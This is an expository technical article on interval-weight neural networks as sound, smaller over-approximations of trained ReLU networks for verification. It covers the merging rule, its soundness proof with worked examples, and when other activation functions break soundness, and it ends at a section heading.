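# Interval-weight neural networks as smaller, over-approximating abstractions of trained networks

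## Networks, output ranges and what an interval weight means

An interval neural network (INN) is a neural network whose weights and biases are intervals, such as [−1, 1], instead of single numbers, so one input leads to a set of possible outputs. INNs are used in formal verification, which proves facts about a system for all cases at once instead of testing them one by one. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) proposes shrinking a trained network that is too large to analyse by merging groups of its neurons, and widening the weights into intervals so that the smaller network can still produce every output of the larger one. A safety proof for the small network then covers the large one too. However, the small network can also produce outputs that the large one never does, and these cause most of the method's problems.

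### A network and its output range

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers. The first layer holds the input. Each later neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ its biases, then

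Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. Training fixes the weights and biases, and from then on the network is an ordinary function from inputs to outputs.

The formula comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It also applies a ReLU to the output neurons, so no output can be negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do the same. Other authors use the output neurons' weighted sums unchanged.

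Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and no biases. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output neuron has no ReLU and subtracts the second value from the first, which always gives x. Changing the last weight from −1 to 1 makes the output neuron add the two values instead, so the network computes |x|. This second version is small enough to check by hand.

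The output range of a network over a set of inputs is the interval from the lowest to the highest value that an output neuron takes on that set. For the |x| network and inputs from −1 to 1, the range is [0, 1]. The reachable set is the set of all output vectors the network produces on those inputs, and with several outputs it contains more information than the ranges. For example, if a network has outputs x and x + 1 and inputs from 0 to 5, the second output always exceeds the first, but the ranges alone don't show this because [0, 5] and [1, 6] overlap.

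### Why a proof has to cover every input

A safety requirement usually has the form "no input in this set leads to an output in that unsafe region". The input set is normally continuous, so it contains infinitely many points, and testing can check only finitely many of them.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

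Earlier certification work tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for the networks, because they may still fail on inputs between the tested ones. A deliberate search for such inputs can also miss them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no small change to an image of a handwritten eight that made the network misclassify it, but exhaustive search found one that made the network label it "two".

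### What exact answers cost

A ReLU is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when the sum is negative. Fixing whether each ReLU is active or inactive makes the network linear, so finding which outputs it can reach becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. For one ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

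Good algorithms skip nearly all of these cases, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to. Katz and colleagues claimed that deciding whether a network can reach a given set of outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accept the claim but found flaws in the proof. One was a small sub-network that was meant to let through only inputs close to 0 or 1 but also lets through everything in between. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

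Their construction also shows why an exact output range is hard to compute. It starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, in which each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its output is the sum of the distances |xᵢ − ½|, minus a penalty for each clause that the inputs leave unsatisfied. The sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the penalty vanishes only if every clause holds. The maximum output is therefore n/2 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A fast method for computing that maximum would also quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

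Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs there are. This result matters more for INNs because merging neurons reduces the number of ReLUs, which drives the computation time.

Katz and colleagues needed about four and a half days of computing in total to prove one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and ran out of time on the other four. Verification has improved a great deal since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On six image classifiers, the tool that won the competition failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

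### Settling for a superset

An over-approximation is a set that contains every output the network can produce, and possibly more. If this set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither do the true outputs, which completes the proof. The network may or may not be safe if the set does overlap the region.

Suppose a quick method reports that the |x| network has outputs within [0, 2] on inputs from −1 to 1. This bound is correct but loose, since the true range is [0, 1]. It is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 3, but not to determine whether the output can exceed 1.5. If a tool reported an output of 1.8 as a violation of the 1.5 limit, that would be a spurious counterexample, because the original network never produces that output on these inputs.

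Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define the output-range problem so that any pair of bounds enclosing all the outputs is a solution, even if the bounds are too wide to be useful. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and a method's value depends on how narrow its bounds are for the time it takes.

### Bounding neuron values with interval arithmetic

The quickest way to get such bounds is interval arithmetic, which calculates with intervals in place of numbers. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar's *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* gives the rules for addition and multiplication. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four numbers obtained by multiplying an end of one by an end of the other. For example, multiplying the ends of [−1, 2] by those of [3, 4]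 gives −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product is [−4, 8].

Both rules are exact when the two quantities vary independently, but they can give too wide an interval when the quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1].

Interval bound propagation applies these rules to a network layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A weighted sum with weights W and biases b turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

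On the |x| network with inputs in [−1, 1], the two hidden neurons have weighted sums x and −x. Both lie in [−1, 1], and after the ReLU both lie in [0, 1]. These bounds are exact. The output adds the two neurons, and interval addition gives [0, 2], twice the true width, because it adds the upper ends even though one neuron is always 0 when the other is positive. In the version that subtracts, the same procedure gives [−1, 1], which happens to be exact.

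Gowal and colleagues find that the bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, but that a network can adapt during training so that the bounds become tight. A network already trained with other aims does not have this benefit.

### Intervals on the weights

An INN puts the intervals somewhere else. In the definition of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, it has layers of neurons like any other network. Each connection from a neuron s to a neuron t in the following layer carries a lower weight Wˡ(s,t) and an upper weight Wᵘ(s,t), and each neuron t after the input layer has a lower bias bˡ(t) and an upper bias bᵘ(t). Values v in one layer can lead to values v′ in the next if, for every neuron t,

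v′(t) = ReLU( Σₛ w(s,t) · v(s) + b(t) )

for some choice of numbers w(s,t) between Wˡ(s,t) and Wᵘ(s,t), and b(t) between bˡ(t) and bᵘ(t). Chaining the layers together gives all pairs of an input and a possible output. If every interval has equal ends, there is nothing to choose, and the INN is an ordinary network.

Here is an INN with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The weight into the hidden neuron is the interval [−1, 1], the weight out of it is 2, and the biases are 0. For the input x = 1, the hidden neuron computes ReLU(w) with w anywhere in [−1, 1], so its value can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output can be anything from 0 to 2. For x = ½, the output can be anything from 0 to 1.

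Merging the two hidden neurons of the |x| network under Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's rule produces this INN, whose output range at each input contains that network's output. When x is positive, w = ½ gives 2 · ½ · x = x, and when x is negative, w = −½ gives −x.

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar describe an INN as an uncountable collection of ordinary networks of the same shape, one for each way of picking numbers from the intervals. For a single input this agrees with the definition above, since one pass through the network uses each weight once. But the numbers picked may differ from one input to the next. In the example, every network in the collection computes 2 · ReLU(wx) for some fixed w, so it outputs 0 for all positive inputs or for all negative ones and therefore cannot compute |x|. The INN covers the |x| network only because w may be ½ for one input and −½ for another.

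An interval weight can therefore take different values for different inputs. Treating it as one fixed, unknown weight can lead to errors about properties that compare two inputs. For example, every network in the collection outputs 0 at x = 1 or at x = −1, but the |x| network outputs 1 at both. Katz and colleagues check one such property, that similar inputs anywhere in the input space get similar outputs, by placing two copies of the network side by side. If an INN replaced the network, each copy would need its own choice of weights. This issue doesn't affect output ranges, which depend only on which values occur for some input.

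The two uses of intervals are easy to confuse, since a tool may well apply interval arithmetic to an INN. Interval bound propagation leaves the original network as it is and bounds what its neurons do on one particular set of inputs. An INN is a different, smaller network, and its intervals stay the same whatever the inputs are. The |x| network shows the difference in numbers:

| Inputs | True output range | Interval bound propagation on the original network | Output range of the INN |
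|---|---|---|---|
| x = ½ only | ½ | ½ | [0, 1] |
| ½ to 1 | [½, 1] | [½, 1] | [0, 2] |
| −1 to 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

Narrowing the inputs to a single point makes interval bound propagation exact. It does not do this for the INN, whose weights remain intervals.

In return, the INN has fewer neurons than the original network. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar show that their algorithm solves at most 2ᴺ linear problems for an INN with N neurons, the same growth as for ordinary networks. Merging each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network into two neurons would cut the hidden neurons from 300 to 12, and the worst case from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems to 4,096. However, the fast verifiers built for ordinary networks do not accept interval weights, so an INN needs its own solving methods.

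## Merging neurons and the proof that nothing is lost

To build an INN from a trained network, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal first partition the neurons of each layer into groups. Each group in a hidden layer becomes one merged neuron. Each input and output neuron forms its own group, so the INN has the same inputs and outputs as the original network. The proof below works for any partition of the hidden layers, even a random one, although the choice affects precision.

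The partition fixes the shape of the small network but not its weights. The INN replaces all the connections between two groups of neurons, which can number in the hundreds, with a single connection. The interval hull of the original weights (the smallest interval containing all of them) is the wrong weight for this connection, though it is an obvious candidate.

### Why the hull alone fails

An example network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with every weight equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0. For the input 1, both hidden neurons have the value 1, and the output neuron adds them to get 2.

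Suppose we merge the two hidden neurons using plain hulls. All the weights are 1, so every hull is [1, 1], and the small network can only output 1 for the input 1. The original network outputs 2, so the abstraction is unsound, and a proof that the small network never exceeds 1.5 would not establish that bound for the original.

The output neuron used to receive two contributions and now receives one. Widening the interval a little would not fix this in general, because merging 50 neurons would make the output too small by a factor of 50. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal instead multiply the hull by the number of neurons in the source group, where the connection starts. In the example, this makes the last weight 2, and the small network correctly outputs 2.

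### The merging rule

Let A be a group in one layer and B a group in the next, and write |A| for the number of neurons in A. The connection from A to B gets the interval with the ends

Ŵˡ(A,B) = |A| · min Wˡ(s,t) and Ŵᵘ(A,B) = |A| · max Wᵘ(s,t),

where s runs over the neurons in A and t over those in B. The merged neuron B gets the bias interval from min bˡ(t) to max bᵘ(t). For an ordinary network, the rule takes the smallest and largest weight between the two groups and multiplies both by |A|.

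The size of B doesn't appear in the rule because each neuron in B computes its own weighted sum, and the merged neuron only has to represent a typical member of B, not the group's total. The biases need no scaling, since each neuron adds its bias once however many neurons feed into it.

In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's example, two neurons in one hidden layer connect to two neurons in the next through the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11. The hull of these weights is [7, 11]. The source group has two neurons, so the hull is multiplied by 2 to give the merged connection a weight of [14, 22].

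For example, suppose the two source neurons have the values 1 and 3. Their weights into one target neuron are 7 and 10, and their weights into the other are 8 and 11. With no biases, the target neurons compute 7 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 37 and 8 · 1 + 11 · 3 = 41. If the merged source neuron has the average value 2, the plain hull [7, 11] gives sums from 14 to 22, far below both results. The scaled interval [14, 22] gives sums from 28 to 44, which include 37 and 41.

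### Merging in several steps

The rule also applies to a network that already has interval weights, so one can merge a few neurons, look at the result and merge again. However, Lal and Prabhakar point out in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that different sequences of merges can lead to different INNs even if the final grouping is the same.

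Merging neurons in stages can give a wider output interval than merging them all at once. For example, a version of the all-ones network with three hidden neurons outputs 3 for the input 1. Merging all three neurons at once gives an outgoing weight of 3 · 1 = 3 and the exact output. Merging two of them first gives the pair an outgoing weight of 2, while the third neuron's weight remains 1. Merging the pair with the third neuron then takes the hull of these weights, [1, 2], and multiplies it by 2 instead of 3, because the pair now counts as one neuron. The weight and the output both become [2, 4], which is still sound but wider than necessary.

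Lal and Prabhakar avoid the problem by leaving the hull unscaled and attaching to each neuron a count of the original neurons it stands for. The scaling happens when the network runs, as each neuron's value is multiplied by its count in the next weighted sum. Merging adds the counts, so the two-step merge ends with a count of 3, a weight of 1 and the correct output of 3. When an ordinary network is merged in a single step, their version and the original rule describe the same set of behaviours.

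### What the theorem claims

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's soundness theorem covers any ReLU network, with ordinary or interval weights, and any partition that leaves the input and output neurons unmerged. For any input, the merged network can produce every output that the original network can produce. The merged network's reachable set and output range over any set of inputs therefore contain those of the original.

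This is difficult to prove because the two networks' hidden layers have different sizes. A layer with 50 neurons may have only two after merging. The proof can't show that the small network computes the same hidden values, so it needs some other relation between the layers.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal relate each list v of values in an original layer to a set AV(v), which contains every list in which each merged neuron has a value between the lowest and the highest value in its group. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020), which re-proves the theorem in a more general form, gives an example with five neurons whose values are 5, 6, 11, 2 and 1. If the first and third neurons form one group and the other three form another, the first merged neuron may have any value from 5 to 11 and the second any value from 1 to 6. The group averages, 8 and 3, are one permitted choice, and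 the proof relies mainly on them.

The main step is to prove, for a single layer, that if the original network takes the values v to the values v′ in the next layer, then the INN can reach every list in AV(v′) from some list in AV(v). Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove this by merging the source neurons first (the left merge), which involves the scaling factor, and then the target neurons (the right merge), which involves only a hull.

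In the example with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, the left merge gives the connection to one target neuron the weight 2 · [7, 10] = [14, 20] and the connection to the other 2 · [8, 11] = [16, 22]. The right merge takes the hull of those two intervals, which is [14, 22], the same interval the full rule gives. A left merge followed by a right merge always matches the full rule, because the minimum over all connections between two groups equals the smallest of the minimums for each target neuron, and likewise for the maximum.

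### The averaging lemma

The left merge rests on a small fact about averages. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the values of the neurons in a group, w₁, …, wₙ their weights into some target neuron, and v̄ the mean of the values. The lemma asserts that there is a number w with

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ = v̄ · w and n · min wᵢ ≤ w ≤ n · max wᵢ.

So a single neuron with the average value can make the same contribution as the whole group, using a weight within the scaled interval.

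The proof sets w = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / v̄, which makes the equation true, and then checks that w lies within the limits. Replacing every weight with the smallest one cannot increase the sum, so the sum is at least min wᵢ · (v₁ + … + vₙ), which equals n · min wᵢ · v̄. Dividing by v̄ gives the lower limit, and the same argument with the largest weight gives the upper limit.

Rewriting the formula makes it clearer what w is. Since v̄ is the total of the values divided by n,

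w = n · (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ), where pᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

Each pᵢ is one neuron's share of the group's total value, and w is n times the average of the weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its neuron's share. The values 1 and 3 give shares of ¼ and ¾. With the weights 7 and 10, w = 2 · (¼ · 7 + ¾ · 10) = 18.5. Multiplying this by the mean value, 2, gives 37, the sum computed earlier.

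Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the lemma for all real numbers, but it is false in that form. Suppose the values are 1 and −1, with weights w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 2. The sum on the left is w₁ − w₂ = 3, but the mean of the values is 0, so v̄ · w is 0 for every w.

The lemma can also fail when the mean is not 0. The values 3 and −1 have mean 1. With weights 1 and 0 the sum is 3, so w would have to be 3, but the lemma only allows w between 0 and 2. Here the shares are 3/2 and −½, and a weighted average with a negative share can fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. The proof fails at the step that replaces each weight with the smallest one, because this lowers the sum only where the value being multiplied is not negative.

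The lemma does hold if none of the values is negative. Only hidden layers have merged neurons, and their ReLU neurons never output negative values, so they meet this condition and the theorem still holds. Sotoudeh and Thakur state the condition explicitly in their version of the lemma. It is not guaranteed for activation functions that can output negative numbers.

Both published proofs divide by the group's mean or total, so the division fails when every neuron in the group outputs 0, which is common with ReLU. Both sides of the equation are then 0, so any w in the interval satisfies it.

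The conference reviews of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper do not mention the missing condition. One reviewer thought the theory looked solid but said they had not checked the proofs.

### Merging the source neurons

The proof for the left merge follows from the lemma. Each target neuron adds up contributions from every neuron in the previous layer. We sort these contributions by group and apply the lemma to each group separately. The merged neuron gets the group's mean value, and its connection to the target gets the weight w from the lemma. The weighted sum is unchanged, so adding the same bias and applying the ReLU gives exactly the original value.

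A merged neuron can have only one value at a time, so that value must work for all target neurons. The mean is suitable because it depends only on the values in the group, not on the weights. Different target neurons need different values of w, but they have separate connections, and the definition of an INN allows each connection's weight to be chosen independently.

In the running example, the merged source neuron has the value 2. This one value reproduces both 37, with the weight 18.5 from [14, 20], and 41, with the weight 20.5 from [16, 22].

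If the original network already has interval weights, the argument starts from the weights within those intervals that produced the values in question. The scaled hull of the intervals contains the scaled hull of those weights, so it still contains w.

### Merging the target neurons

The proof for the right merge has to show that a merged target neuron can take every value between the lowest and highest values in its group. Let t₁ and t₂ be the neurons with these values, and let z₁ and z₂ be their weighted sums, including biases, before the ReLU.

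The merged neuron may use the weights and bias of t₁, those of t₂, or any mixture of the two, because a hull contains everything between its members. If it mixes them in the proportions 1 − β and β, its weighted sum is (1 − β)z₁ + βz₂. As β goes from 0 to 1, this sum takes every value from z₁ to z₂. The next step depends on the signs.

If neither sum is negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and the merged neuron can output every value from z₁ to z₂. In the example, it can output any value from 37 to 41 by mixing the weights 18.5 and 20.5.

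If neither sum is positive, both neurons output 0. So does every other neuron in the group, since its value lies between theirs. The merged neuron only has to output 0, which it does with the weights of either of the two neurons.

When z₁ is negative and z₂ is positive, the two neurons output 0 and z₂, and the merged neuron must be able to output any value y between them. Since y also lies between z₁ and z₂, mixing the two neurons' weights in proportions 1 − β and β, with β = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁), gives a weighted sum of exactly y. The ReLU does not change this sum because it is not negative. Mixing the weights in the same proportions as the outputs would give too small a sum whenever y < z₂, because z₁ is negative.

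In the |x| network, for example, the input 1 gives the hidden neurons weighted sums of 1 and −1 and outputs of 1 and 0, with a mean of ½. Averaging the weights 1 and −1 equally gives the merged neuron a weight of 0, so its output is 0 instead of ½. A mixture of three quarters of the weight 1 and one quarter of the weight −1 gives a weight of ½ and the correct output.

Sotoudeh and Thakur replace the three cases with one argument. ReLU is continuous, so as the weighted sum moves from the lowest in the group to the highest, the output passes through every value in between, including the mean.

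### From one layer to the whole network

Together, the two halves prove the claim for a single layer, and chaining the layers extends it to the whole network. Let v₀ be an input and v₁, …, vₖ the values that the original network computes from it, layer by layer. The INN can reach every list in AV(vₖ) from some list in AV(vₖ₋₁), which it can reach from some list in AV(vₖ₋₂), and so on back to the input. The abstraction leaves the input and output neurons unmerged, so AV(v₀) contains only v₀ and AV(vₖ) contains only vₖ. The INN can therefore produce vₖ from v₀, as the theorem claims.

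The argument also works forwards, which gives an explicit way to choose the weights. For any given input, Sotoudeh and Thakur pick each layer's weights so that the group means of one layer map exactly to the group means of the next. The network with these weights produces the original output for that input.

They illustrate the abstraction with a network that has the same two hidden neurons as the |x| network but three outputs: the sum of the two neurons, the first alone and the second alone. Merging the hidden neurons gives an input weight of [−1, 1] and output weights of [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2]. The following table shows the weights from these intervals that reproduce the original outputs at two inputs.

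| Input | Original hidden values | Merged value | Weight from the input | Weights to the outputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0, 1 | ½ | −½ | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |

The original network distinguishes the two inputs by which hidden neuron is active, but the merged neuron has the same value in both rows, so this distinction is lost. The INN still covers both outputs because the weights after the merged neuron can differ. However, this also lets it output 1, 0, 1 at the input 1, which the original never does.

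### Why inputs and outputs stay separate

The input neurons are left unmerged for two reasons. Both networks must take the same inputs for their input-output pairs to be comparable. The averaging lemma also requires nonnegative values when neurons are merged, and inputs may be negative because they have not passed through a ReLU. For a group of one neuron, the lemma holds trivially whatever the sign, because the mean is the neuron's own value and w is its own weight.

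Merging inputs with different signs can break the argument. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂). When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, both outputs are 1. The merging rule would give the merged input neuron a weight in [0, 2] to the first output and in [−2, 0] to the second. If the merged input is zero or positive, the second output is 0, and if it is negative, the first output is 0, so no value of the merged input, including the average, makes both outputs 1.

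Merging output neurons would do less damage. By the single-layer result, the merged output could take every value between the lowest and the highest original output, so its range would contain the ranges of all the outputs in the group. But it would no longer be clear which value belongs to which output. ACAS Xu compares the scores of five advisories, so a single merged score would be useless there.

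### No bound on the extra outputs

The theorem guarantees that the INN's outputs include the original ones, but it doesn't limit what else they include. Any such limit would have to depend on the weights. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden neurons, both with incoming weight 1, and outgoing weights of 100 and −100. For the input 1, the two contributions cancel and the network outputs 0. Merging the hidden neurons gives the outgoing weight 2 · [−100, 100] = [−200, 200], so with a ReLU at the output the INN can output anything from 0 to 200. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make this range arbitrarily wide, while the original output remains 0.

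Two of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how far the method over-approximates, and one of them also asked how many false alarms this would cause. In their published reply, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal pointed to their experiment, in which the output range generally narrows as the INN gets more neurons, but they did not give a bound.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a different rule, which merges neurons only if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. The neurons in a group then always have equal values, and the reduced network, whose weights are ordinary numbers rather than intervals, computes exactly the same function as the original.

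In one of Prabhakar's examples, one target neuron receives the weights 1 and 3 from a group of two neurons, and another receives 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the merged connection gets the weight 4 with no loss. The 2019 rule uses only the smallest and largest weights, so it would assign 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6] and lose precision even though an exact merge exists.

Exact matches like this are rare in trained networks, so Prabhakar also allows the biases and totals to differ by up to a tolerance δ. The reduced network is then no longer exact, but its outputs stay within a computable distance of the original ones. For ReLU networks, let m be the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. Following the error through k layers gives a distance of at most

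b · ((2m)ᵏ − 1) / (2m − 1),

where b is δ multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of groups and the size of the neurons' values.

For a network shaped like those of ACAS Xu, with layers of 50 neurons and seven layers of weights, this would be about 10¹² · b if the largest weight were 1. Such a bound has little practical use unless δ is almost 0, in which case hardly any neurons can merge. The published formula for b is also wrong for networks with biases. One of its terms limits the neurons' values to a constant times the size of the input, so every neuron would have to be 0 when the input is 0. But a ReLU neuron with a bias of 10 and no other contribution has the value 10. Replacing that term with a true upper bound on the neurons' values corrects the formula.

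Even a tight bound of this kind would serve a different purpose from the 2019 theorem. Prabhakar's reduced network gives one output for each input, which may differ from the original network's. Using it in a safety proof requires widening its outputs by the error bound, whereas an INN's outputs already include the original network's.

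## Which activation functions and weight sets keep the abstraction sound

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's theorem covers only ReLU networks and interval weights. Many networks use other activation functions, and intervals describe a set of weights crudely because they limit each weight separately and ignore relations between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise both the activation functions and the weight sets. In their abstract neural networks, a set of matrices replaces each weight matrix (the table of weights leading into a layer). The possible outputs for an input are the outputs of all the ordinary networks that can be formed by picking one matrix from each set. An INN is the special case in which each set contains all matrices whose entries lie within given intervals.

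The activation function turns out to decide whether merging is sound, while the shape of the weight sets mostly affects precision.

### Merging as matrix multiplication

Let M be a weight matrix with one row for each target neuron and one column for each source neuron. Merging a group of source neurons replaces their columns with a weighted average, and merging target neurons does the same to rows. Both steps are matrix multiplications. The matrix C has one column for each source group, which contains the proportions of that group's average. The proportions are non-negative, add up to 1 and are 0 for neurons outside the group. A matrix D does the same for the target groups. The product

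DᵀMC

then has one row for each target group and one column for each source group. Finally, each column has to be multiplied by the number of neurons in its source group. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this column scaling, and it is the factor |A| of the original merging rule.

In one of their examples, M has the rows (1, −2, 3), (4, −5, 6) and (7, −8, 9). Suppose we merge the first two source neurons in the proportions ¾ and ¼, and the first and third target neurons in equal proportions. Averaging the first and third rows gives (4, −5, 6), the same as the second row. The weighted average of the first two columns is ¾ · 4 − ¼ · 5 = 1.75, which we scale by 2 to get 3.5. Both rows of the merged matrix are therefore (3.5, 6).

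The proportions depend on the input, because the averaging lemma weights each neuron by its share of the group's total value. The abstract weight set must therefore contain the scaled result for all of the infinitely many possible choices of C and D.

Sotoudeh and Thakur show that finitely many are enough if the weight sets are convex, which means that they contain every mixture of their members. It suffices to use the merges that pick one neuron from each group instead of averaging. In the example there are two ways to pick a source neuron and two ways to pick a target neuron, which gives four scaled matrices:

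| Target picked | Source picked | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 2, 3 | 8, 6 |
| first | second | −4, 3 | −10, 6 |
| third | first | 14, 9 | 8, 6 |
| third | second | −16, 9 | −10, 6 |

Mixing them in the proportions ⅜, ⅛, ⅜ and ⅛ gives the matrix computed above. Each of these is the product of a proportion in C and a proportion in D, such as ¾ · ½ = ⅜. The same calculation works for any C and D, so a convex set that contains all the picks also contains all the averages.

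The number of picks is finite but can be very large. It is the product of all the group sizes in both layers, so for two layers of 50 neurons, with each layer grouped into 25 pairs, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Intervals avoid enumerating the picks because each entry's smallest and largest values can be found separately, which gives the original merging rule. Octagons, described below, also avoid the enumeration because each of their constraints involves only two entries. General polyhedra have no obvious way to avoid it.

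Without convexity, the picks alone can be unsound. For example, merging the two hidden neurons of the |x| network by picks gives an incoming weight of 1 or −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. If the weight set contained only those two incoming weights, the small network could output only 0 or 2 at input 1. The true output is 1, which requires an incoming weight of ½.

### What octagons and polyhedra add

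An octagon bounds each weight, as an interval does, and also bounds the sum and difference of any two weights. For two weights, this gives a region with up to eight sides. A polyhedron allows any linear inequality on any number of weights.

The three-output network from the previous section has outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Merging its hidden neurons by picks gives the outgoing weights (2, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 2). Intervals let the second and third weights vary separately between 0 and 2, while the octagon also constrains them to add up to 2.

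In the original network, the first output always equals the sum of the other two. The octagon version preserves this relation, but the INN doesn't. At input 1, the INN can output 1, 1, 1 if the merged value is ½ and all three outgoing weights are 2.

However, octagons do not remove every spurious output. The octagon version can still output 1, 0, 1 at the input 1, as the INN can. Ruling this out would require linking the incoming weight to the outgoing weights. No choice of weight set can do this, because each layer has its own set and the weights in different layers are chosen independently.

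Octagons also lose relations with other coefficients. Suppose one hidden neuron has outgoing weights 0 and 0 to two outputs, and another has 1 and 2. Merging them gives the scaled weight pairs (0, 0) and (2, 4), so the second weight should always be twice the first. If the first weight is 1, intervals allow the second to be anything from 0 to 4, octagons allow anything from 1 to 3, and a polyhedron allows only 2.

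It is unknown whether this extra precision justifies the extra computation. Sotoudeh and Thakur published code for their framework but no experiments, and leave the effect on verification times to future work.

### Two conditions on the activation function

Sotoudeh and Thakur's soundness theorem holds for all these weight sets, but it imposes two conditions on each activation function σ. Firstly, σ must never be negative. Secondly, it must have what they call the weakened intermediate value property: for any numbers a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ there is a number b between a₁ and aₙ with

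σ(b) = (σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ)) / n.

The averaging lemma needs the first condition, and the second allows a merged neuron to output its group's mean.

Every continuous function has the second property, and so do some discontinuous ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct a function that takes every rational value, and no irrational one, on every open interval. It is discontinuous everywhere, but a suitable b always exists because the mean of rational numbers is rational. No one would train a network with this function, so in practice the condition amounts to continuity.

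The proof uses the theorem's two conditions only for layers with merged neurons. Output neurons aren't merged, so their sign doesn't matter. The theorem as stated is stricter and excludes the networks in the paper's own examples, whose output neurons have no activation function and can therefore be negative.

### One network, three activation functions

The three-output network shows what happens when each condition fails. Merging its two hidden neurons gives an INN with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weights [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2], whichever activation function the hidden layer uses. The table compares the original network with the INN at input 1.

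| Hidden activation | Original hidden values | Original outputs | What the INN can output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | includes 1, 1, 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | never two outputs of opposite sign |
| Threshold at 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | first output is 0 or 2 |

The ReLU row is the sound case from the previous section. Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant, here 0.5. The second hidden neuron therefore has the value −0.5 instead of 0, which makes the third output negative while the first two are positive. The INN has only one hidden neuron, whose outgoing weights can't be negative. Each of its outputs is either 0 or has the same sign as that neuron, so the INN can't produce 0.5, 1, −0.5.

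This can make a safety proof wrong. Suppose an output is unsafe when its first component is positive and its third is negative. The INN never produces such an output, so a verifier would declare the original network safe, but that network produces one at input 1.

The error is easy to miss if one looks at each output separately. At the input 1, each of the INN's outputs can be anything from −1 to 2. These ranges contain the original network's outputs of 0.5, 1 and −0.5, but the INN cannot produce all three values together. In a deeper network, this can lead to an output range that excludes the original network's output. For example, further unmerged layers could compute the smaller of the first output and the negated third output. The original network would output 0.5, while the INN could never output anything above 0.

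The threshold function returns x if x is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. It is never negative, so it fails only the second condition. At the input 1, the merged neuron's weighted sum is at most 1, so the neuron's value is 1 if the weight is exactly 1 and 0 for every other weight. The first output is twice that value, so it can be 0 or 2 but not 1. A verifier that analysed this INN exactly could "prove" that the first output never lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

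### In what sense the conditions are necessary

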